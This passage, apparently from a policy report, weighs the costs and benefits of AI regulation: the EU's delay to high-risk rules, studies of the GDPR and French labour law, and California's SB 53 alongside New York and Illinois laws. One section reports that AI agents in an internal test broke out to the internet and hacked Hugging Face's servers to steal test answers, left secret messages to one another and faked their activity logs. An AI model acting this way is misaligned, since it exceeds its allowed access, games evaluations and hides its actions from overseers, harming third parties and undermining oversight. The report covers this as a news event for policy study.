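Large companies pressed harder for a delay. In the call for evidence, which drew just over 500 responses on the whole package, many businesses wanted to change the high-risk timetable but disagreed about how. Some asked for about a year without penalties, others for a postponement until the standards were published, and others for different dates in different industries. Many small firms asked instead for support tools, subsidised assessments and guidance, though the European DIGITAL SME Alliance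 had asked for a delay. Almost all the non-governmental organisations that responded opposed changing the timetable and warned that a change would discourage companies about to invest in compliance.

### The protection lost through delay

Postponing the high-risk rules also harms the people they would protect. The Commission acknowledged this harm in a short passage but did not estimate it.

The European Commission accepted that the new timetable "could delay the attainment of the positive effects" on fundamental rights. It weighed this against the risk that the rules would be "practically not feasible or extremely costly" to apply on time, which would restrict companies' freedom to conduct business, and concluded that the delay appeared proportionate. It also wrote that benefits to society, such as less discrimination by AI systems, might arrive slightly later.

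The Commission expected the omnibus to have no effect on safety, because it would leave the Act's scope and its substantive requirements for each level of risk unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the accompanying staff document, in which the Commission admitted that protection of fundamental rights might be delayed. A medical device that reaches the market before the requirements apply does not have to meet them, so a delay can postpone protection against injury as well as discrimination. In the omnibus proposal itself, the Commission said it did not expect the amendments to change the Act's impact on fundamental rights.

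The argument about feasibility has some merit. A rule that companies cannot work out how to follow may protect few people, so the loss from postponing it may be small. But the Commission's survey does not suggest that compliance was impossible. As the Commission interpreted it, companies would have paid about a third more, or roughly €2,000 to €2,400 extra per system at the Commission's 2021 cost per system.

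To compare that sum with the protection lost, officials would have had to estimate the loss as well. Suppose a hiring program screens 300,000 applicants a year and unfairly rejects 2 per cent of them, and the Act's requirements on data quality would halve that share. Over a 16-month delay, the program screens 400,000 people and unfairly rejects 8,000, of whom the Act would have spared 4,000. Real figures would be difficult to find, because officials would have to know how often such programs make unfair decisions and how far the Act would correct them while standards were missing. But the Commission based its estimate of savings on the answers of nine or 18 companies, and a rough range for the harm would not have been much less reliable.

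### Savings without costs

*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, argues that the Commission claimed to have made a cost-benefit analysis but had only added up savings. Under the Better Regulation Toolbox, the Commission's own handbook for policymakers, officials who estimate savings should also assess benefits and indirect costs, so that a cheaper rule does not turn out to be less useful.

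Registration is the Delors Centre's best example. Providers that judged their systems exempt from the high-risk rules had to list them in a public database, where authorities and citizens could find them. Without this duty, authorities may have to spend more to find out which companies have exempted themselves and whether they were right to. The total saving of €148,500 would pay for about two and a half officials at the €60,000 a year that the Commission assumed for national authorities. If the 27 member states together needed three more people to find unregistered systems, the change would cost more than it saved.

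The Delors Centre raises a similar objection to the training figure, since governments cannot encourage companies to train their staff without spending money on courses and materials. The Commission counted the €222.75 million that companies would save but not the public money that would replace part of it. Its estimate for the delay also left out the new costs that companies already prepared for August 2026 may face in adapting to the changed rules.

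The think tank overstates its case when it writes that the Commission did not consider potential costs for any of the amendments. For the transfer of supervision, officials estimated that member states would need at least 117 posts to do the work themselves, then subtracted the 55 posts that the AI Office would need instead. This was a simple comparison of costs with savings, and it shows that officials could make one when they had the numbers.

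In its defence, the Commission says the amendments are targeted and technical, so any costs of adapting to them should be small. That fairly describes letting more companies write shorter documents, but not the postponement, because a safety requirement's start date determines which products must meet it. Niestadt points out that, under the Toolbox, the Commission should carry out an impact assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options, as it had with the delay.

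The lack of evidence could also become a legal problem. The Delors Centre says the EU's Court of Justice does not always require a formal impact assessment, but does expect legislators to have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. A court reviewing the delay would find an estimate of companies' savings based on a handful of survey answers, and only the Commission's opinion that those savings justified the lost protection.

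## What studies of earlier regulation found

Because forecasts of what a rule will cost can be too high or too low, economists have studied what happened to investment, products and patents after governments regulated other activities. The studies that best support opponents of AI safety rules concern French labour law and the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

### How difference-in-differences works

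The number of start-ups that raise money in Europe changes every year for many reasons, so a fall after a new law may have nothing to do with it. Economists therefore look for a similar place without the law and compare how much each place changed, a method known as difference-in-differences. In an invented example where Europe adopts a privacy law and the United States does not, they would compare the change in the number of start-ups raising money in each place.

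| Deals per month | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| United States | 100 | 110 | +10 |

A simple before-and-after comparison suggests that the law cost Europe 10 deals. But if European deals would otherwise have grown as American ones did, Europe would have had 110, so the loss is 20:

(90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20

Europe is therefore 18 per cent below the level it would have reached, although its deals fell by only 10 per cent.

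The calculation assumes that the two places would have followed the same trend without the law. Researchers can check whether the two places moved together before the law, but not whether they would have continued to. If Europe had a recession and America did not, the method would attribute the damage to the law.

The method also assumes that the law has no effect on the comparison group. Suppose the law led investors to move five deals from Europe to America. Without the law, America and Europe would each have had 105 deals, so Europe lost 15. The method still gives 20, because it counts the five deals both as a European loss and as American growth.

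### Venture investment after the GDPR

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared ventures in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018, using 21,726 funding deals from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. It allowed for differences in unemployment, inflation, interest rates and economic growth. After the GDPR took effect, EU ventures made 17.6 per cent fewer deals, and raised 39.6 per cent less per deal, than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

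The two regions had followed similar trends before May 2018, which supports the comparison. But the data cover only about four months after the law took effect, and the size of the effect depends on the statistical model. The estimated fall in the number of deals is 9 per cent in one alternative model and 23 per cent when May 2018 is left out.

ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) used these results to claim a fall of more than 50 per cent, apparently by combining the estimates for the number and size of deals. Both estimates are relative to the American trend, so they do not mean that European funding halved. When Jia and colleagues directly estimated the total amount raised, one version of their model gave a fall of 26.5 per cent.

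They stressed the harm to new ventures, but their results by age are less tidy.

| Age of venture | Number of deals | Amount raised per deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 years | −19.0 per cent | −27.1 per cent |
| 3 to 6 years | No significant change | −31.4 per cent |
| 6 to 9 years | No significant change | −77.3 per cent |
| More than 9 years | −29.5 per cent | No significant change |

The number of deals fell most among the oldest ventures after the GDPR. If the law mainly imposed fixed costs that small companies could not afford, the drop should have been largest among the youngest. Some of these differences may be chance, since there were far fewer deals in the older groups.

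Jia and colleagues also estimated that young EU ventures would lose between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs. They calculated this by dividing the estimated loss of investment by the amount such ventures raise per employee each year, not by observing actual job losses. The amount per employee could be anywhere from $123,000 to $1.02 million, because Crunchbase gives only a range for each company's staff size.

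*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the version published in 2021, also found a decline relative to the rest of the world, so the result does not depend only on an American boom. Another analysis by Jia and Wagman, described in a press release on PR Newswire, found effects of different sizes, with 26.1 per cent fewer deals and 33.8 per cent less money per deal.

It is unclear how much investment disappeared and how much moved. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that their method would overstate the effect if investors had switched to American ventures. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, found that American investors became less likely to lead a group of investors in an EU venture or to fund one alone. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American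 investors made about 80 deals a month with EU ventures in 2014 and about 50 after the GDPR took effect, while their deals with American ventures rose from 200 a month to about 350. This is consistent with some switching, but American venture investment may also have been growing for other reasons.

### Apps that left Google's store

The largest estimate of harm from the GDPR concerns mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2 per cent.

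Most of the apps that left had few users. Together they accounted for about 3.3 per cent of usage, so consumers lost little. The fall in new apps was potentially more serious, because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues used a model of consumer demand to estimate that the benefit people get from apps would eventually fall by 32 per cent, assuming that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps.

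Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group to test this assumption. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1 per cent of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the average shares ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. If these countries are treated as a comparison group, the GDPR appears to have had little effect on departures. Janßen and colleagues conclude instead that the law affected developers everywhere, since it applies to anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU. But they also found that the apps had disappeared from stores aimed at other countries, even though a developer worried only about EU law could have withdrawn an app from Europe and kept selling it elsewhere.

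Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed another explanation, that Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps. The decline began when 116,654 apps vanished on 29 March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. That looks more like a decision by Google than thousands of separate decisions by developers. The number of apps in Apple's store, where developers must renew their membership every year, did not drop in a similar way.

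Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and ruled them out because the changes they knew of came too early or too late. They also noted that the apps that left had received fewer updates and were more likely to ask for sensitive data. Both patterns fit the GDPR as well as a purge of outdated apps and apps without a privacy policy. The Oxford explanation also has a timing problem, because it partly attributes the departures to a new technical standard for apps that, according to a source it cites, became a requirement in late 2018, after the largest wave of departures.

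The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a purge by Google cannot explain. The result for new apps is therefore more convincing than the result for departures, though a maturing market could have reduced new apps in both stores at once.

The best direct evidence that the GDPR removed some apps comes from a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, but its results suggest that the GDPR did remove apps, though possibly far fewer than a third of them.

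### French companies with 49 employees

In France, a company with 50 or more employees must set up a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and fund a works council, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to study whether regulation discourages innovation. A company with 48 employees has a reason not to develop a new product if the extra sales would require it to hire two more people.

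One study combined tax records with patents for 182,347 French companies from 1994 to 2007. The share of companies with a patent rises with size but dips just below 50 employees. The dip could have causes other than regulation, so the study also examined what happened when companies' export markets grew. It measured this growth by what foreign countries bought from suppliers outside France, so a French company's own success could not affect it. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, growing markets generally led to more patents, but much less so in companies with 45 to 49 employees.

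This is stronger evidence of cause than the app study provides, because companies just below the threshold share an economy and a legal system with the companies they are compared with. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. Most of the loss came from companies innovating less as they grew, not from fewer companies entering the market.

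The loss was confined to patents for small, incremental improvements. Aghion and colleagues reason that a company willing to cross the threshold will try for a breakthrough large enough to justify the cost. But they cite work by Griffith and Macartney that compared countries' employment laws and found the opposite, a loss of radical innovation but not of incremental innovation. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) report in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* that some companies also moved from radical to incremental innovation after the GDPR. So it is unsafe to assume that regulation spares the most important inventions.

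### Rules that prompt innovation

The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed regulation can make companies more innovative. For example, a factory that must cut its solvent emissions might invent a way to recycle the solvent. In the weaker version of the Porter hypothesis, the rule leads to an invention that would not otherwise exist. In the stronger version, the invention also saves the factory more than it spent on compliance. Supporters of the stronger version have to explain why the factory had not already made such a profitable change.

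Jaffe and Palmer tested Porter's hypothesis in 1997 by comparing industries' compliance costs with their patent applications. They found little evidence of a relationship, as Jia and colleagues note. The result supports neither Porter's hypothesis nor the opposite claim that industries with higher compliance costs invent less.

The evidence for a positive effect is better in employment law. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian compared American states that introduced protections against dismissal at different times, and found that the protections increased innovation. They attribute this to employees putting more effort into new ideas when the company cannot easily threaten to fire them. Autor, Kerr and Kugler studied the same changes in state law and found that productivity and employment fell. A rule can apparently encourage invention while making companies less efficient, so a rise in innovation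 does not show that the rule did no economic harm.

The weaker version of Porter's idea is more plausible for AI safety. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it told Newsom that SB 1047 would encourage developers to invest in the science of reducing risk. The GDPR had a comparable effect. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report growing demand for technology that protects privacy. But a developer that invents a better test for dangerous capabilities may still release its model later than it would have without the rule.

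One review of the research concluded that regulation does not consistently suppress or promote innovation. It found more consistent evidence that uncertainty about rules discourages investment, and cites a study of medical devices, which need approval from American regulators. Companies with the first device of its kind spent about a third longer in the approval process than companies that followed, and the delay shrank when regulators published objective guidance. This suggests that regulators can speed up new products by saying clearly what they expect. The study cannot show how many devices the law prevented, because all the companies it compares were subject to the same law. The effects of uncertainty are also difficult to separate from those of regulation, because a new law with vague duties creates uncertainty.

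### Studies of AI rules

A few researchers have looked directly for effects of AI rules. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) examined data on medical devices that use AI, from before and after the EU announced the AI Act. They found no sustained, statistically significant change over six years in most of their data on device approvals, new patents and venture funding. In data from one source, the OECD, the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

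This finding counts against predictions that the announcement alone would drive AI health companies away. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the Act's duties, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The published GDPR study found considerably smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterward. Investors in medical AI may similarly react only when companies have to comply.

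*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund paper, examines how share prices moved around the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Companies with a larger EU presence that were also hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns. This suggests that investors did not expect the Act to ruin AI companies in Europe. But they may have expected it to protect established companies from new competitors, which would raise those companies' share prices while harming innovation.

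Italy's privacy regulator imposed a harsher restriction when it blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on the code-sharing site GitHub. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

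Investors reacted more uniformly. Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 per cent during the ban, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Both studies measure the effects of suddenly losing a tool, which is more disruptive than waiting longer for a new one. They also concern the chatbot of early 2023, and losing a model that can do a day's programming on its own would probably harm a company much more.

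### What carries over to frontier rules

The GDPR applies to even the smallest companies, unlike SB 1047, and this difference matters most for fixed costs. The median EU venture in Jia and colleagues' data raised $1.42 million per deal, so a compliance cost of $100,000 would take 7 per cent of that. Compliance would have to cost $7 million for a single model to be as heavy a burden on a developer just above SB 1047's $100 million threshold.

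Other research also suggests that the GDPR hurt smaller companies more. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covered 6,387 websites and found that the smallest lost the most traffic. A study of 61 countries, cited by Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, found that profits fell an average of 8 per cent at companies heavily exposed to EU markets. The effect was larger for small technology companies, while big IT service providers had no significant decline. The fall in venture deals after the GDPR is therefore a poor guide to how SB 1047's paperwork and audits would have affected Google or OpenAI.

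The French study is more relevant to the bill's thresholds. A developer planning a $105 million training run could have avoided every duty by spending $95 million instead, much as French companies stop at 49 employees. That option would matter little to a developer planning to spend $1 billion, which would have to give up building a frontier model to stay under the threshold, but it could matter more to a young company approaching the threshold for the first time. Unlike the French rules, which act like a tax that grows with the company, the cost of an annual audit need not rise in proportion to a developer's budget.

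Liability could affect large developers as much as small ones. Under the GDPR, authorities can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, so the maximum fine grows with the company. SB 1047's largest penalties would likewise have risen with the cost of training. None of the GDPR studies separates the fear of fines from the cost of compliance, though one German developer told Janßen and colleagues about removing several small apps "to minimize the risk". An open-weight developer unsure how a court would interpret "reasonable care" might withdraw a much more valuable product for the same reason.

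Delayed or cancelled releases also harm every company that builds on the regulated developers' models, even if there are few such developers. The Italian studies are closer to this situation than the GDPR studies because they measure losses among a tool's users instead of its makers. But if a rule delays a new model by two weeks, users still have the older one, so they lose only the difference between the two models over those weeks.

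Researchers who study frontier AI rules soon after they take effect may miss some of the effect. In the website data, weekly visits were 4.88 per cent lower three months after the GDPR took effect and 10.02 per cent lower after 18 months. The decline deepened as authorities enforced the law, not when the compliance deadline passed. Nearly a quarter of the websites gained traffic, even as the average loss grew.

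### The harm that these studies do not count

Studies that count patents, apps or deals treat every missing product as a loss to society. Jia and colleagues warned that society could benefit if the ventures that failed to get funding would have been harmful. Janßen and colleagues left any privacy benefits that consumers do not notice out of their estimate of consumer losses. The French study models the rules as a tax, so it leaves out any benefit that workers get from a health and safety committee.

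Some researchers have measured part of the GDPR's benefit. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024), a difference-in-differences study of 294 publishers' websites over 21 months, finds that the law reduced trackers by about 1.7 per site. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions fell by 6.5 percentage points, or 2.3 points after allowing for an existing trend. But fewer trackers are only a means to privacy, and *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, concludes that researchers have done little to measure whether the law achieved its stated aims.

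This problem is worse for frontier safety rules, because they are meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a rule halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Over five years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 95 per cent without the rule and 97.5 per cent with it. A researcher comparing a place with the rule to one without it would most likely count zero catastrophes in both, even though the rule had halved the risk.

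## What happened after frontier AI rules took effect

SB 1047 never took effect, so its opponents' predictions can only be tested indirectly. The closest tests are SB 53, in force in California since January 2026, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's compulsory audits, shutdown duty and ban on releasing dangerous models, so an uneventful first year is weak evidence of how SB 1047 would have affected innovation. Visible damage would have been stronger evidence, because the stricter bill would presumably have done at least as much.

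### The companies that SB 53 covers

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that the law's computing threshold is several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. This is wrong, since at least three models had passed 3 × 10^25 operations by mid-2024, and the threshold is less than four times that. The article also says that no current model meets the threshold, which is doubtful because Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

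Outsiders still have to guess which models count as frontier models. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists what a developer must publish when it releases one, including the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a summary of the risk assessments, but the list does not include the amount of computing used. The computing threshold for frontier models also includes later modifications, so a model can cross it after its original training has ended.

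Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but the Attorney General can seek civil penalties only from large developers. We therefore can't use California's record to test the prediction that safety rules would crush start-ups. Brookings mentions some venture investors who worry that small companies will be pressured to adopt similar practices, and others who see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. It gives no figures for either effect.

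### Safety frameworks and the first accusation

Each large developer writes its own framework, which must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from using its models internally. The law then requires the company to keep the commitments in its framework, which would otherwise be voluntary.

Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that duty by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety commitments (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The Midas Project argued that if the commitments were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little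 of a company, only that it choose a safety plan and be honest about following it.

The dispute is evidence that SB 53 creates some legal risk, but the accusation did not delay the model because OpenAI had already released it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company that can be fined, although fines for several violations could add up. A developer can also lower its risk by promising less in its next framework. That would cost almost nothing, and compliance would then look cheap because the law required less of the developer.

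Companies that already had such a framework probably spent little more than before. Brookings reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said its requirements largely matched the company's existing practices. The quarterly reports are a clearer addition. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, even if nothing has changed. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these filings could become a formality unless officials analyse them and learn something. An analysis by the California State Assembly says legislators made the summaries confidential, so the public cannot judge whether officials are learning from them.

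The cost of complying with SB 53 could also rise without a new law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks must be among the choices California makes in implementing the law. A 20-page framework and a 200-page one might both satisfy the current wording, but the longer one would take much more work.

### The hack that nobody had to report

The most serious test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally exploited a software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the open-source AI company. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI disclosed the hack on 21 July.

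SB 53 did not require the hack to be reported. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Under the law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes harm such as death or injury. The agents had also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, but deception by a model is reportable only if it occurs outside an evaluation and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

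The gap resulted partly from bargaining. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators made a late round of changes to SB 53 that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Both changes reduced what the law could cost a developer. Because of the first, the state learned of the hack from OpenAI's announcement instead of from a mandatory report. That missing report is a drawback to weigh against SB 53's light burden when citing the law as proof that safety rules are cheap.

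Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. That is plausible, since several of the bill's provisions could have brought such an incident to the state's attention, but no court or agency ever interpreted its wording. The more certain difference is the annual audit the bill would have required. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A compulsory auditor would have been harder to restrict and therefore more expensive for OpenAI.

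In August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Companies rarely ask for duties that they expect to ruin them, so the request suggests that OpenAI considered the extra cost bearable. But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure at the time, and it proposed a narrow definition of these incidents, covering conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. It had also already begun some of this work, so a legal duty would have raised its costs less than those of a rival that had not.

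The public doesn't yet know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the Office of Emergency Services will only start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If companies are doing less than the law requires, that may partly explain the absence of complaints about its cost.

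### A lawsuit that does not depend on SB 53

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

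On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports two main grounds: that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance under state law, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Neither ground depends on SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack.

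No court has ruled on these allegations, but having to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty, and a court order could change how it develops models, which SB 53 barely does. A frontier developer's largest known legal risk over AI safety in California therefore comes from general law, which would exist without either of Wiener's bills. This supports the argument SB 1047's supporters made in 2024 that developers already faced liability for unreasonable risks. It also means a company's legal bills in California are a poor measure of what SB 53 costs.

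When it announced the suit, the Attorney General's office said the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in it did nothing to invite. Estimates of compliance costs leave out such losses, even though a rule that prevented the break-in would have moved the expense from the victim to the developer.

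### Moves, delays and withheld models

No frontier developer appears to have publicly blamed SB 53 for leaving California, withholding a model or postponing a release. Companies and trade associations that oppose state regulation would gain from publicising a clear example, so the absence of one is some evidence that the law had no such effect. The evidence is weak because a company can delay a launch by two weeks without saying why, and executives choose office locations for many reasons.

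Developers do challenge Californian laws that they consider harmful. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Both laws were about to take effect, but the suit did not concern catastrophic risk. This suggests that a developer may object more to revealing a commercial secret than to publishing its own safety plan.

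The best-documented interruptions of 2026 came from federal security decisions, which restricted access to a few of the most capable models more visibly than California's safety law did. On 12 June the federal government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). Two weeks later OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*. CSIS describes the same administration as firmly deregulatory and opposed to state AI laws it considers burdensome.

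### Investment, jobs and what companies tell investors

When Newsom signed SB 53, he cited California's shares of AI job postings and venture funding in 2024. A fair comparison would need the same figures for all of 2026, which will not be complete until 2027.

Even those figures could be misleading. Suppose AI investment in California was $100 billion in 2025 and $155 billion in 2026, but would have reached $160 billion in 2026 without the law. A politician could cite the 55 per cent growth as proof that the law did no harm, although it had cost the state $5 billion in investment. Nobody can observe the $160 billion. Economists would normally estimate it from similar states, but no other state has a similar concentration of frontier developers. A single funding round for one San Francisco company could also be several times larger than the effect they were trying to measure.

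The number of employees has other weaknesses as a measure. If few companies leave California, one reason may be that moving would not reliably free them from SB 53. The total might also stay the same even if developers hired more compliance staff and fewer researchers.

Securities filings could provide better evidence about individual companies, because a company that sells shares to the public can face legal penalties for misleading investors, while exaggerating in a letter to a legislator rarely has consequences. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, now has to describe its risks under securities law.

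Such filings still need careful reading, because lawyers list almost every imaginable danger in the risk section. Investors are more likely to sue over a danger the company left out than over one that never happened. A warning that AI laws "may" raise costs is therefore only an argued claim. A reported compliance cost, or a product the company says it delayed because of a named law, would be much stronger evidence. A company that spends billions on computing might also leave out a compliance bill of a few million dollars because it is too small to matter to investors, so the omission would be modest evidence that the cost was low.

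### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act is a harder test than SB 53 in some respects. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any American state law. Providers' decisions on whether to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice offer some evidence of how burdensome they thought the rules were.

Most leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Mistral signed within a month of joining the chief executives' call for a two-year pause. Following the code gave companies more legal certainty than working out their own method, so Mistral's signature does not prove that the code was inexpensive to follow, but the company evidently preferred complying to leaving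 its home market.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that went beyond the Act. Meta still had to meet the Act's requirements by other means for any model it offered in the EU.

xAI took a more revealing position. It signed the chapter on safety and security and rejected the rest, calling the copyright provisions an overreach and saying that other parts of the code would harm innovation. The chapter it accepted is the part most similar to SB 1047 and SB 53. An opponent of the code as a whole might therefore have little objection to safety testing, and a count of signatories cannot separate the two.

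Several well-known AI products reached Europe late or became unavailable there, but the companies and authorities involved gave reasons other than the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

| Product | What happened | Law or authority involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy blocked it for about a month | Privacy law |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Reached the EU about two months after a wide international launch | Privacy law |
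| Apple's AI features for iPhones, 2024 | Apple held them back in the EU until 2025 | Competition law for large digital platforms |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, 2024 | Meta withheld them from the EU | "Unpredictable" European regulation, during a dispute over using personal data for training |
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | People who were not US citizens lost access | American export controls |

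The first four cases all began before August 2025, so the general-purpose duties could not have been their direct cause. Blaming the AI Act for them attributes the effects of one law to another. They do support the broader complaint that European digital regulation as a whole can delay AI products. The American export directive could also mislead later comparisons, because a researcher who counted only the models missing from Europe in June 2026 might have blamed the EU for a decision made by the US government.

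The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so the period of enforcement is very short. A company might have signed the code in 2025 expecting a lenient first year, and could change its behaviour after the first large fine. The GDPR's effects on websites similarly grew once authorities began to enforce it.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have since passed laws similar to SB 53, which provides a test of the prediction that state rules would fragment the national market. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, effective January 2027. Gluck's comparison shows how much of the compliance work a developer could reuse.

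| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Extra work for a company that follows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, on ten topics | Almost identical | Little or none |
| Transparency report | At or before release | Almost identical | Little or none |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | A second report, on the shorter deadline |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | A second report |
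| Registration | None | Ownership and contact details, renewed every two years | A new filing |
| Fees | None | A share of the state office's costs | A new expense |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Separate risk in each state |

The California and New York laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, so a developer does not need separate tests for each state. Complying with both adds work, but it is mostly administrative. New York also charges developers a fee to fund a state office. If the office cost $8 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The two states' requirements could still diverge, because New York's regulators can write detailed rules of their own.

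New York's law became milder before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings. CSIS reports that an earlier requirement for outside evaluations was left out of the signed law after fierce opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final law while asking for a federal one. Other parts of the industry remained hostile. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's own president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the law, when he ran for Congress.

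CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while milder ones that resembled industry practice became law. Researchers can therefore observe the cost of only the duties that passed, not the ones companies fought hardest against. They cannot learn from SB 53 and the RAISE Act whether annual audits and shutdown duties would have been expensive.

Illinois is the exception. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also resembles SB 53 but requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Such audits were one of SB 1047's most disputed requirements, so Illinois should provide the first direct evidence of what they cost.

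## The claim that rules would cede ground to China

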